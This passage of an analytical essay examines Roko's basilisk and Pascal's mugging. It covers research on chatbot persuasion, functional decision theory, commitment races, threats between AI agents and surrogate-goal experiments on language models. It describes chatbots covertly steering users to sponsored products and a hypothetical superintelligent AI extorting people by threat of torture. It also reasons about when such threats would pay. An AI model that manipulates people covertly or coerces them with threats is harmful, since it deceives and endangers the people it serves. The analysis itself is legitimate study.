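The group looks optimistic even though every answer is correct, because the scale doesn't let the few people at high risk report how far above average their risk is. Small samples add to the problem because they often include too few of the people who will get the disease. A sample of 20 has a 36 percent chance of including none. People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are, which can make an accurate estimate of their own risk look too optimistic by comparison.

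Harris and Hahn showed only that the usual method can't distinguish optimistic people from realistic ones. Rare good events provide a better test because the arithmetic makes unbiased people look pessimistic about them instead of optimistic, while real optimists would still expect to be lucky.

The same objection applies to some claims about persuasion. If a few people are extremely gullible, most people are right to say they are less gullible than average. The objection matters less for the bias blind spot, because Chandrashekar and colleagues asked participants to rate themselves and others separately. If participants resemble the people they are rating, the two averages should match. The American participants may not have been typical Americans, but they would have had to be very unusual to explain a gap of nearly two points on a nine-point scale.

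### How far do chatbots move people?

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 ordinary political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the last of the study's three experiments, the best-known models moved opinions 9 to 12 points more than a control condition did. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the initial effect.

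Giving the models information about each participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive. This is relevant to the basilisk, which is supposed to have power over people because it models each of them so well. A few facts about someone are far from a simulation of their mind, but a persuader apparently doesn't need to know much about a person to change their opinion.

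Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first two studies, AI moved opinions by about 14 points, compared with 8 points for elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI.

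Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions a second time, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

AI can also change what people do. In another of the 2026 studies, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so what a person thinks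 of a threat may be a poor guide to whether they would pay.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people debated a controversial topic with a chatbot, and their opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's stance moved towards theirs. Smithsonian magazine describes an experiment in which chatbots shifted American voters' ratings of candidates by just over two points, but ratings in Canada and Poland by about ten.

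These results show that people can be influenced, but not that a predictor scenario could influence them in the same way. The AI in the 2026 experiments seems to have persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, about 37 per conversation, while the mugger and basilisk scenarios contain almost none.

### Do people notice the influence?

The best way to test whether people feel invulnerable to manipulation would be to have them predict how much a chatbot will influence them, then measure how much it does. The closest evidence is from *First Impressions* (2026), which relies on what people said afterwards. Participants made decisions using AI summaries and information from other users, then ranked which had influenced them more. The summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants ranked them first, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful.

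In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2 percent of participants chose a sponsored product when a chatbot was instructed to promote it, compared with 22.4 percent when sponsored products appeared in ordinary search results. Most did not realise the chatbot was steering them. Participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

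*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a smaller experiment, in which 53 participants rated a chatbot that shifted their moral judgments as no more convincing than a control chatbot. The paper concludes that participants were unaware of the influence. But a sample this small could easily miss a modest difference in ratings, and people can notice that a conversation changed their minds without thinking that the other side argued well.

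People can sometimes tell that they are being influenced. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants noticed when an AI used their personal information in its arguments and acknowledged that it had influenced them, but they still changed their rankings. Those who rated their own expertise as low both reported more influence and were influenced more. So people can be partly right about how easily they are swayed, even if most underestimate it.

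Knowing the persuader's aim in advance helps more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them cut its effect from about 13 points to 6.3. They also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. Telling them only that they were talking to an AI made no such difference. The mugger and the basilisk make their aim obvious, so people who hear the threat are already on guard. That could explain much of their resistance, even if they don't overestimate how strong-minded they are.

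### An experiment that would test the link

None of these studies tests whether feeling invulnerable causes people to dismiss predictor scenarios. A survey that found a correlation between the two would not show that the feeling causes the dismissal, because someone who has already dismissed the basilisk as silly will naturally say that it could not manipulate them.

A proper test would change how vulnerable people feel and then present them with a threat. Participants could forecast how far a chatbot will move their opinion, and then talk to it. Half would see their forecast next to their actual shift, much as Sagarin's participants saw that a fake expert had fooled them. The other half would see a stranger's results. Some people's opinions would not move, and the feedback would reassure them, so the researchers would need to compare everyone in each group, not just those who had misjudged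 themselves.

Each participant would then learn that they might lose a $5 bonus unless they gave up $1 of it now. For half of each group, the threat would come from an AI that had read their earlier answers and predicted whether they would give in. For the rest, a random draw would decide who lost the money. The researchers would record how likely people thought the loss was, whether they gave up the $1, and whether they chose to read a fuller explanation of the threat. These measures would show whether people disbelieved the threat, gave it little weight in their decision, or refused to think about it.

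If people dismiss predictors because they feel invulnerable, seeing their own mistake should make them more willing to pay the AI, and should have less effect on those who face the random draw. If threats work like Sagarin's advertisements, seeing their own mistake should make people less willing to pay the AI. The experiment would need about 785 people in each of the four groups, or 3,140 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two effects. An ethics committee would probably allow a threat to a $5 bonus but nothing much worse, so even a clear result would leave some doubt about how people respond to a threat of torture.

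## Why would a predictor carry out its threat?

People have a good argument for dismissing Roko's basilisk, whether or not it is why they do so. Torturing someone for a choice they made years ago would use the AI's resources and could not change the choice. This argument is decisive if the AI judges its acts only by their effects, but not if it chooses whole policies, because a policy of punishing people might influence those who foresee it enough to be worth the resources.

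Even so, carrying out threats benefits the AI only if people behave differently depending on whether it would punish them. Nobody today knows enough about a future AI to tell a real threat from a bluff, which is probably the best reason to ignore the basilisk. A policy of refusing all threats also helps, but it protects an individual much better against a threatener that picks its victims than against one that threatens everybody.

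### Punishing people for the past

An ordinary extortionist carries out threats so that later victims will believe him. A gang that burns down one shop can expect the other shops on the street to pay sooner. Roko's AI can't benefit in this way, because by the time it exists, it's too late for anyone to hasten its arrival. Pascal's mugger gets nothing more from a victim who has already refused, but he may still benefit from carrying out his threat if he has other people to rob.

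Yudkowsky agreed that the most obvious obstacle to the basilisk is that an AI gains nothing by punishing people for the past, but he didn't think this settled the matter. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a guide by the LessWrong moderator Raemon, reprints his comments from 2014. Yudkowsky pointed out that the objection relies on causal reasoning, which many people reject when it implies that two rational players should betray each other in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates does worse than if they had betrayed, whatever the other player has done. An AI that punishes people for the past likewise uses resources for no later benefit. If a theory makes the first sacrifice rational, it might make the second rational too.

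An AI that started out as a causal reasoner might rewrite itself to keep its promises and carry out its threats, because other agents will deal with it on better terms if they expect it to do so. But only future dealings would give it a causal reason to make this change, so it would gain nothing by extending the new rule to choices people made before it existed. A basilisk therefore has to reason about policies from the beginning, or come to do so for some other reason. Defenders of the basilisk reply that an AI might well have learned to reason this way before it became powerful, and would then see no reason to stop.

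### Choosing a policy instead of an act

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out a theory of this kind. A causal reasoner asks which act would have the best effects. A functional reasoner treats a decision as the output of a procedure and asks which output would have the best results, taking into account every place where someone runs the same procedure or has an accurate model of it. The outputs match even if neither affects the other, just as two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both give 7,336 when adding 6,288 and 1,048.

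Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman playing a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin in another room. If both cooperate, each gets $1 million. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal reasoner defects, because defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons identically, so each gets $1,000. A functional reasoner expects her twin to reach whatever conclusion she reaches, so she compares $1 million with $1,000 and cooperates. She reasons the same way in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has an accurate model of her, and takes one box.

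The theory can also lead people to refuse blackmail. In another example from the paper, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and once the program is running she can't stop it. She predicts her victim perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay.

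Causal and evidential reasoners both pay the blackmailer, because by the time she contacts them, $1,000 is the smaller loss. She knows this, so she targets them. A functional reasoner instead compares a policy of paying, which loses $1,000, with a policy of refusing, which means she never makes contact.

This protection depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. If she has a 0.09 percent chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 payment. At 0.11 percent, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and paying would be the better policy. In general, refusing is better only while the chance of such a mistake is below the payment divided by the harm threatened, which is one in 1,000 here.

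The basilisk threatens something far worse relative to its demand. If torture is a million times as bad as donating, refusing is the better policy only if the chance that the AI comes to exist and punishes a refuser anyway is below one in a million. So even when people choose by policy, huge stakes can make up for a tiny probability, which is the problem Pascal's mugger exploits.

Evidential reasoning, the usual argument for one-boxing, protects people from manipulation less than it seems to. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would do $1 million of damage. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter saying that either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and will not pay. An evidential reasoner pays, because paying would be strong evidence that she has no termites. But paying does not affect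 whether she has termites, and any predictor who knows how she reasons can keep sending her such letters. Causal and functional reasoners both refuse to pay.

Many philosophers would say that functional decision theory confuses a useful disposition with a rational choice. Wolfgang Schwarz explains this standard view in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) with an example in which Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald refuses and exposes her, both of them suffer, so he does better to pay. He would be safer if Stormy knew he was irrational enough to expose her, but exposing her would still be irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares think that refusing is rational, even for someone who is holding the blackmail letter and knows the blackmailer has made a mistake, though they admit that this conclusion is odd.

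Both sides agree that people with a reputation for refusing attract less blackmail. They disagree about what to do once a threat has arrived, but this disagreement matters less for the basilisk, because people have to decide before the AI exists. However, the theory is unfinished. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* describes formalising precommitment (binding oneself in advance) as an important open problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know whether their theory is the best one.

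### When does a threat pay?

Suppose a threatener gains 10 units from each person who complies and loses 1 unit each time it punishes someone who doesn't. Suppose also that nobody complies without a threat.

If the threatener can predict individuals, it will leave alone anyone it knows will refuse, because it would gain nothing from the threat and lose 1 unit by carrying out the punishment. This is true whatever everyone else does, so a person can protect themselves by being someone who refuses.

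The threatener may be unsure about a person, though. If it thinks the person has a probability *p* of giving in, it expects to gain

10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

from threatening them. This is positive whenever *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. Someone who seems 80 percent likely to refuse is still worth threatening, for an expected gain of 1.2 units. To be safe, a person has to seem at least 91 percent likely to refuse, so a half-hearted resolution isn't enough.

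Now suppose the threatener has to treat everyone alike, perhaps because it can't tell people apart or because it adopted a general rule before learning about them. The table shows its results if it threatens 1,000 people.

| People who comply | Gain from compliance | Cost of punishment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 950 | −450 |
| 90 | 900 | 910 | −10 |
| 91 | 910 | 909 | +1 |
| 300 | 3,000 | 700 | +2,300 |

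The threat is profitable if more than 1 in 11 people comply. If 300 people would comply and one of them refuses instead, the threatener's profit falls from 2,300 units to 2,289, so it will still carry out the threat and punish the new refuser along with the others. A single refusal makes the threat unprofitable only if exactly 91 people would otherwise have complied.

Someone who accepts functional decision theory might reply that they are also deciding for everyone who reasons exactly as they do. If that describes 250 of the 300 compliers, all 250 will refuse, leaving 50 compliers and a loss of 450 units. But real people may not reason alike enough for this to work. In the Newcomb experiments with a supposed AI predictor, people who made the same choice often gave different reasons for it, and some of those reasons made no sense.

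A threatener that can predict individuals may also have a way to deter people from refusing. If it always spares refusers, everyone has an incentive to become one. It might therefore punish known refusers too, losing 1 unit each time, to discourage others from joining them. This would turn the first case into the second, and refusers would lose their protection. The strategy works only if people learn of the rule while they are still deciding whether to become refusers, and if enough of them then choose to comply.

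The figures of 10 and 1 are only illustrative. Making threats benefits the predictor when the share of people who comply exceeds the loss from punishing one person divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from one complier. If the loss were 0.001 units instead of 1 and the gain stayed at 10, the predictor would benefit with about one complier in 10,000 people. A superintelligent AI might lose very little by punishing someone, so the fact that hardly anyone obeys the basilisk is less reassuring than it would be with an ordinary extortionist.

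### Real threats and bluffs

In the example, the threatener either threatens people and follows through or leaves them alone, but it could also bluff. Yudkowsky's main argument in 2014 was that an AI would much rather have people believe the threat than spend resources carrying it out. The AI has a reason to follow through only if its victims can tell whether it would. He thought this would require very strong knowledge of the AI, and wrote that nobody on Earth, including himself, could set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

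The same figures can express his argument. Let *r* be the share of people who comply if the AI really will punish refusers, and *b* the share who comply if it is bluffing. The AI's average result per person is:

- Real threat: 10*r* − (1 − *r*), or 11*r* − 1
- Bluff: 10*b*

If people can't tell a bluff from a real threat, *r* equals *b*, and bluffing is better by 1 − *r*, which is what the AI loses by punishing everyone who refuses. This is true even if 90 percent of people comply. The AI does better by punishing only if this raises compliance enough to make up for that loss. If 20 percent would give in to a bluff, more than 27.3 percent would have to give in to a real threat.

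A commenter on Raemon's guide asked why it would not be enough for torture to make people slightly more likely to cooperate. A slight increase would be enough if punishment used few resources. If it used 0.01 units per person, compliance would only have to rise from 20 percent to a little over 20.08 percent. But some increase has to come from what the AI actually does. People who worry about the basilisk count towards both *b* and *r*, since they worry just as much if the AI they imagine never hurts anyone.

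Some forum users have argued that the threat may still work on people. They say a person needs to understand only the part of a superintelligence's reasoning that concerns punishment, which could be as short as Roko's argument. If the AI and the person both work through the same few steps, their conclusions are linked, as in the case of the twins. They add that the AI could save resources by punishing people in only a small random fraction of the worlds where it exists.

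The weak point in Roko's argument is the step from understanding it to acting on it. The AI could work through the argument, see that it frightens some people, and still not torture anyone. A person who knows only the argument can't rule this out. Twins can rely on each other because they share the whole decision procedure, including the steps after those they have thought through. Carrying out the threat would take fewer resources if the AI punished people in only a few worlds, but that wouldn't help people know whether it will.

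Raemon makes a similar point more strongly, writing that a person who vaguely imagines a future AI is not simulating it in any useful sense. He guesses that he would want a brain at least the size of a planet before trying, though his point doesn't depend on the exact size. Yudkowsky also said he was keeping further objections to himself in case someone found a way around this one. Other people can't check those objections, so they have no reason to be more confident because of them.

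Threats can also backfire. In the discussion of Roko's original post, a commenter said that the prospect of torture was more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the developers' gates than to bring in donations. Roko agreed and said he was on the side of the mob. If most people react like this, *r* is lower than *b*, and an AI that wants to exist is better off when nobody suspects it of planning to punish people.

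Yudkowsky's argument is much less useful against a threatener that can communicate. Pascal's mugger says what he will do, so his victim doesn't have to work it out from a model of the mugger's mind. The mugger would also rather bluff, but he might be able to show that he means it, for example by demonstrating his powers.

### Who commits first?

A policy of refusing threats removes the motive to make them only if the threatener takes the policy into account. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what may happen if it doesn't. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver now has to swerve or crash. Similarly, an agent that commits to punishing refusers before considering how they will respond leaves them to choose between giving in and being punished.

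Kokotajlo counts an agent as committing "first" if the other agent learns of its commitment before settling on one of its own, even if the first agent does not come earlier in time. An AI that exists centuries from now could therefore be first, if people picture it as already committed and then decide what to do. A person could instead be first by firmly resolving to ignore all such threats and never considering this one in any detail. That gives some support to Yudkowsky's advice not to think about distant blackmailers.

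If each side commits without checking what the other has committed to, both lose. The threatener in the example loses 1 unit by punishing someone who was never going to comply, and that person suffers for nothing. An AI that can foresee this has a good reason to check before it commits. Kokotajlo worries that it also has a reason to hurry, since waiting lets someone else commit first.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) began as a rebuttal, arguing that an AI could easily resist being influenced in this way by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the blogger reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and kept only the narrower claim that the proposed solution could stop a small clash between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

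People also have trouble committing to anything. Kokotajlo once resolved always to act on the policy he would have chosen in advance, and was later glad that he couldn't bind himself to it. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and notes how badly this could have gone if she had been able to commit. Someone who has sworn never to pay a blackmailer may well pay when threatened. A good predictor would know this, so the oath would not deter it.

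Weak will is less of a danger with the basilisk than with ordinary blackmail. Giving in to a blackmailer takes one frightened moment, but giving in to Roko's AI means handing over all your disposable income for years. Someone who can't stick to a policy is unlikely to keep paying for that long, and they can refuse simply by carrying on as before.

Someone who refuses to give in to threats also needs to know what counts as one. Ignoring every conditional demand would rule out ordinary trade, since a shopkeeper also withholds bread unless the customer pays. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree slightly about which demands are reasonable. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments force them into all-out war. The basilisk is an easier case, because few people would confuse a threat of torture with an offer to trade.

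### Norms among many agents

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about when agents can cooperate without communicating, thinks the picture used so far, of one threatener and its victims, is wrong. In *acausal normalcy*, he argues that if distant civilizations can influence one another by reasoning about each other, there are probably many of them, and shared norms will matter more than any deal between two.

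Critch starts from the usual story, in which two civilizations simulate each other simulating each other, and so on without end. This takes a great deal of computation. Each civilization would need far less to write out an argument about what the other will accept, and certain results in logic allow two such arguments to support each other without an infinite regress. A civilization can also reason this way about what a great many others would value or tolerate, rather than about one particular partner, and it can refuse to deal with those that break the rules.

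Critch suspects that the most widely accepted norms would concern boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home. He sees moral philosophy as humanity's rough attempt to work them out. Torturing people for failing to serve you would violate these norms. Raemon compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not, who have their own rules and relationships.

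Norms against extortion would make it less profitable if other agents enforced them. Suppose the threatener in the example loses 5 units' worth of cooperation from others for every person it threatens. Then 11*p* − 1 must be more than 5, so threats benefit it only if more than 6 in 11 people comply, instead of more than 1 in 11.

But Critch doesn't claim that such norms would keep anyone safe. He points out that people often violate norms they accept, and he strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey the ones he describes. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, who developed another policy-based decision theory, asks why civilizations would settle on norms at all when they might merge their goals into one. Dai also thinks many civilizations may lose control of the AIs they build. If so, most of the agents in Critch's society could be AIs with goals nobody intended, which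 would make it even harder to say what they would tolerate.

Another commenter accepts that norms might hold among established agents but compares humanity to foolish explorers entering a jungle. The jungle's inhabitants may have reached a settlement that does nothing for newcomers. Defenders of the basilisk make the same argument with animals. People generally keep promises to one another but exclude animals from these agreements because animals can't take part in them. A superintelligent AI might likewise exclude humans.

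This reply creates a problem for defenders of the basilisk. If people are too simple to take part in such agreements, they are probably also too simple to be the targets of acausal threats, which require them to understand the threatener. Humans cause animals a great deal of suffering but don't try to blackmail them acausally. An AI that regards people as we regard cattle might treat them terribly, but for its own purposes, not to influence their past actions.

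Critch's point about written arguments means a victim would need less knowledge, since proving one fact about an agent takes less work than simulating it. One anxious reader of Raemon's guide found this more frightening than the original story. But people can't prove much about a program without some description of it, and nobody has a description of an AI that does not exist yet.

### Threats between AI systems

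A commenter on Raemon's guide agrees that acausal extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AIs, but worries about what will happen once powerful AIs exist, whether or not they share human goals. Two AIs might be able to read each other's code, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict. The threatened AI could then check whether a threat was real, which would give the threatener a reason to mean it. The threatened AI could also prove that it would never give in, which would protect it better than any human promise.

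Current models may be some way from this. Chan (2025) studied language models in situations where agents influence each other without communicating, in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*. A reader replied that the work had shown that models are inclined to reason as the twins do, but that different models would need additional, possibly quite advanced abilities to cooperate successfully in this way.

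Most recent research concerns threats that AIs could make openly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that letting AI agents make binding promises may also let them make credible threats. Ransomware, for example, works better if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. The victim doesn't have to imagine anything for these threats to work, so objections based on what people can know about a distant AI don't apply.

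Researchers study such cases as commitment games, in which each player first makes a commitment and then acts. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that players can sometimes reach a better outcome by committing not to carry out certain threats, because this makes others willing to cooperate. Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments are more flexible, but players may have to reveal their strategies or source code to make them, which may be impractical. The basilisk's victims lack similar but more extensive knowledge about it.

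The Center on Long-Term Risk (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives an example of how firm commitments can cause the conflict they were meant to prevent. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource, and neither can check what the other has done until both are locked into a conflict. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but it might fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

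The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to make such failures less harmful without deciding who should give way. One method is to give an AI agent a surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on language models. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent gives her what she wants. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

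In the earlier example, a surrogate goal would change only what happens to the refuser, leaving the threatener's gain of 10 and loss of 1 the same. This avoids a weakness of never giving in, which is that someone may carry out the threat anyway. But Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about burned money, or she will go back to her original threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and checked whether models responded to surrogate threats the same way they responded to ordinary ones. Telling a model about the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, and so did having it translate the surrogate threat into an ordinary one and then answer that in a separate conversation, where nothing reminded it that the threat was harmless.

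The preliminary tests give reason to doubt that AI agents will have a sensible policy on threats by default, though the experiments used models from 2023 and are weak evidence of how current ones behave. Some of the models seemed inclined never to give in to any threat. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to rewrite their instructions to the models to get more varied and less gullible behavior before they could test anything else.

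## Should a larger threat be believed less?

A threatener gains nothing by raising the stakes if the threat becomes less believable at least as fast as it grows. One can reasonably argue that credence should fall about this fast when a stranger claims that vast numbers of lives depend on one person. However, someone who followed this argument strictly would keep doubting the stranger even after watching him tear open the sky. The argument also gives much less protection against smaller threats, such as the basilisk's.

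A separate defence is that for every imagined agent that punishes an act, another might punish its opposite. This can work when the stakes are moderate, but if they are enormous, the two possibilities have to cancel almost perfectly, and there is no good reason to expect that.

### How fast does credence have to fall?

Suppose a mugger threatens to kill N people, and your credence that he can and will do it is k / N^a. Here k is your credence in a threat to one person, and a sets how fast your credence falls as the number of people grows. The expected number of deaths is

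N × k / N^a = k × N^(1 − a)

The table shows the result if k is one in 1,000.

| People threatened | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |

Suppose the probability that a mugger will carry out a threat of size N falls in proportion to 1/N^a. If a is below 1, the expected harm grows with N, so a mugger you turn away can keep raising N until you give in. If a is exactly 1, the expected harm is the same for every N. If a is above 1, larger threats carry less expected harm than smaller ones.

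Even when a is 1 or more, you might still have a reason to pay. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines a mugger who offers to save an enormous number of people for $5, and a listener whose credence is exactly one divided by that number. The listener expects to save one life for $5, which is a good reason to pay. A credence that falls this fast stops the mugger from succeeding just by naming a larger number, but k must also be small for the listener to have reason to refuse.

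### Baumann's reply to Bostrom

Bostrom's Pascal can be exploited because he gives a single probability that the mugger will keep any promise, whatever its size, before hearing the promise. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replies that no such probability exists, because a larger promise is less likely to be kept. Pascal had reasoned this way when the mugger offered him 20,000 livres, and Baumann notes that the mugger did not object. Baumann compares Pascal's position to a game in which whoever names a number first loses.

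*Pascal's Mugging and the Order of Quantification* states the same reply formally. The mugger claims that for every probability there is a stake large enough to make paying worthwhile. The reply is that the probability depends on the stake and, for every stake, is low enough to make the expected value of paying negligible.

Refusing to name a probability first is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the probability should fall so fast. A man who promises 20,000 livres needs to have that much, and few people do, but magic may have no such limit. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that if the mugger would use the same magic to keep a large promise as a small one, our credence should depend on how likely he is to have the magic rather than on the amount. This goes slightly too far, since even magic might run out, but Baumann's argument still doesn't show that *a* is as high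 as 1.

The mugger's request for Pascal's wallet is also evidence that he lacks the powers he claims. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, point out that someone with limitless powers would be unlikely to want it. If your credence in his powers is one in a billion before he asks, and such a being would be 1,000 times less likely than an ordinary crook to ask, your credence should drop to about one in a trillion when he does. But it drops by the same factor however much he promises, so he can offset this by promising 1,000 times as much.

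### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson offered a better reason in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. He suggested that situations in which many people are hurt have little correlation with what any random person claims to be able to cause. Yudkowsky later called the resulting reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

The idea is that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of very many others. Suppose one person's choice settles what happens to everyone in a world of a million people. Before you know anything about who you are, the chance that you are that person is one in a million. In a world of a trillion people, it is one in a trillion. The prior, the credence you start with before looking at the evidence, is therefore inversely proportional to the number of people affected. This makes a equal to 1 for a reason that doesn't depend on wanting to keep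 your money.

In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Gwern objects that assigning lower prior probabilities to larger effects seems absurdly pessimistic about ordinary problems. Global warming could affect the billions or trillions of people who may live in the coming centuries, so we would have to start out believing that humanity has almost no chance of doing anything about it.

Yudkowsky answers that strong evidence can overcome a low prior. He supposes that the reachable universe could one day support 10^80 centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the 100 billion or so humans who have ever lived. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then about 10^−68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. Human eyes send the brain roughly a million bits a second, so looking around the room is enough to convince you that you live on Earth.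 The leverage penalty is therefore a poor reason to dismiss concern about humanity's future, even if the stakes are astronomical.

The argument assumes a finite population, but Gwern points out that in an infinite universe, everybody could be in a position to affect a vast number of others. The argument also covers only claims that the listener can affect many other people. Bostrom's mugger promises happy days to Pascal alone, and Roko's AI threatens whoever hears Roko's argument, so the penalty applies to neither. Counting moments of life instead of people would extend the penalty to Bostrom's mugger, because a day that decides the next quadrillion days must be rare, but it would barely penalize a threat to torture one person for an ordinary lifetime.

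### Can a mugger exploit your prior?

Gwern argues for a equal to 1 by asking which priors a mugger could exploit. If a is below 1, the mugger can raise his offer. If a is above 1, he can split the offer into small pieces, asking for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once and promising a correspondingly smaller reward each time. The smaller promises are much more credible, so someone who would reject the large deal might accept all the small ones and lose the same $20.

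Someone whose a is exactly 1 can accept one of the two offers and refuse the other, although Gwern thinks they would treat both alike. Suppose you think the chance of receiving a promised R dollars is 0.02/R. Your expected reward is then 2 cents for any R, so you would pay a penny for a promise of $1 but not $20 for a promise of $2,000. The mugger can still get $20 from you by making the penny offer 2,000 times.

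A person can avoid the trick by treating 2,000 offers from the same mugger as one large offer, since the mugger either has the money or doesn't. But this works just as well if a is above 1. The possibility of exploitation is a good argument against a value below 1, but it doesn't favor exactly 1 over a higher value.

### Why complexity is not enough

The complexity penalty that worried Yudkowsky in 2007 halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe therefore starts with a probability of about one in a million.

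This rule severely penalizes a typical large number. Writing out an arbitrary number of around 10^100 takes about 332 bits, and halving the probability 332 times multiplies it by about 10^−100. So for arbitrary numbers, the complexity penalty grows about as fast as the leverage penalty. But the mugger can pick a googolplex, a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, which takes only a few words to describe and so gets only a small penalty.

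In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky adds that the problem needs far larger numbers than people usually give as examples. A full description of the mugger's powers, universe and motives might well take more than 332 bits, enough to offset a promise to save 10^100 lives, but it could not plausibly take the roughly 10^100 bits needed to offset a promise to save a googolplex. He complains that the 10^18 happy days promised by Bostrom's mugger are too few, because he would readily put the chance that a random person has such powers below one in 10^18.

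### De Blanc's result

The trouble goes beyond muggers. The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that an agent with this kind of prior may be unable to calculate the expected value of anything. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that meets three conditions:

- It gives some positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits what it has observed.
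- A computer could calculate a floor, above zero, for each of these probabilities.
- Its utilities have no upper limit on their size, and a computer could find outcomes with utilities as large as you like.

The proof uses a sequence that grows faster than any a computer can calculate. Its nth term is the largest output that any of the first n computer programs produces. De Blanc constructs a sequence of hypotheses whose stakes grow this fast. Their probabilities can't shrink as quickly, because they stay above the computable floor. The stake multiplied by the probability is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many hypotheses, so the sum of these products never settles on a finite value.

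*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to whole policies for an agent that acts repeatedly. If both the good and bad outcomes are unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent has no basis for choosing between paying the mugger and walking away.

De Blanc's simplest remedy is to limit how much any outcome can matter. Gwern objects that an immortal being with such a limit might reach it and then have no reason to do anything, even eat. Another remedy is to consider fewer hypotheses. LessWrong's entry on the mugging warns that the theorem doesn't prove unbounded utilities inconsistent, since it could equally be a reason to reject the prior. The leverage penalty replaces that prior with one in which probabilities fall as the stakes rise, which violates the theorem's condition that probabilities stay above a computable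 floor.

Other theorists try to fix the arithmetic instead. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), some keep unbounded utilities and rank gambles without giving them numerical expected values. The paper itself assigns infinite values of different sizes. This makes the sums meaningful, but it would do little to deter a mugger, because any chance of a gamble with a higher order of infinity still beats any chance of one with a lower order.

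A leverage penalty isn't sufficient on its own either. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal says his credence that the mugger will deliver x happy days is

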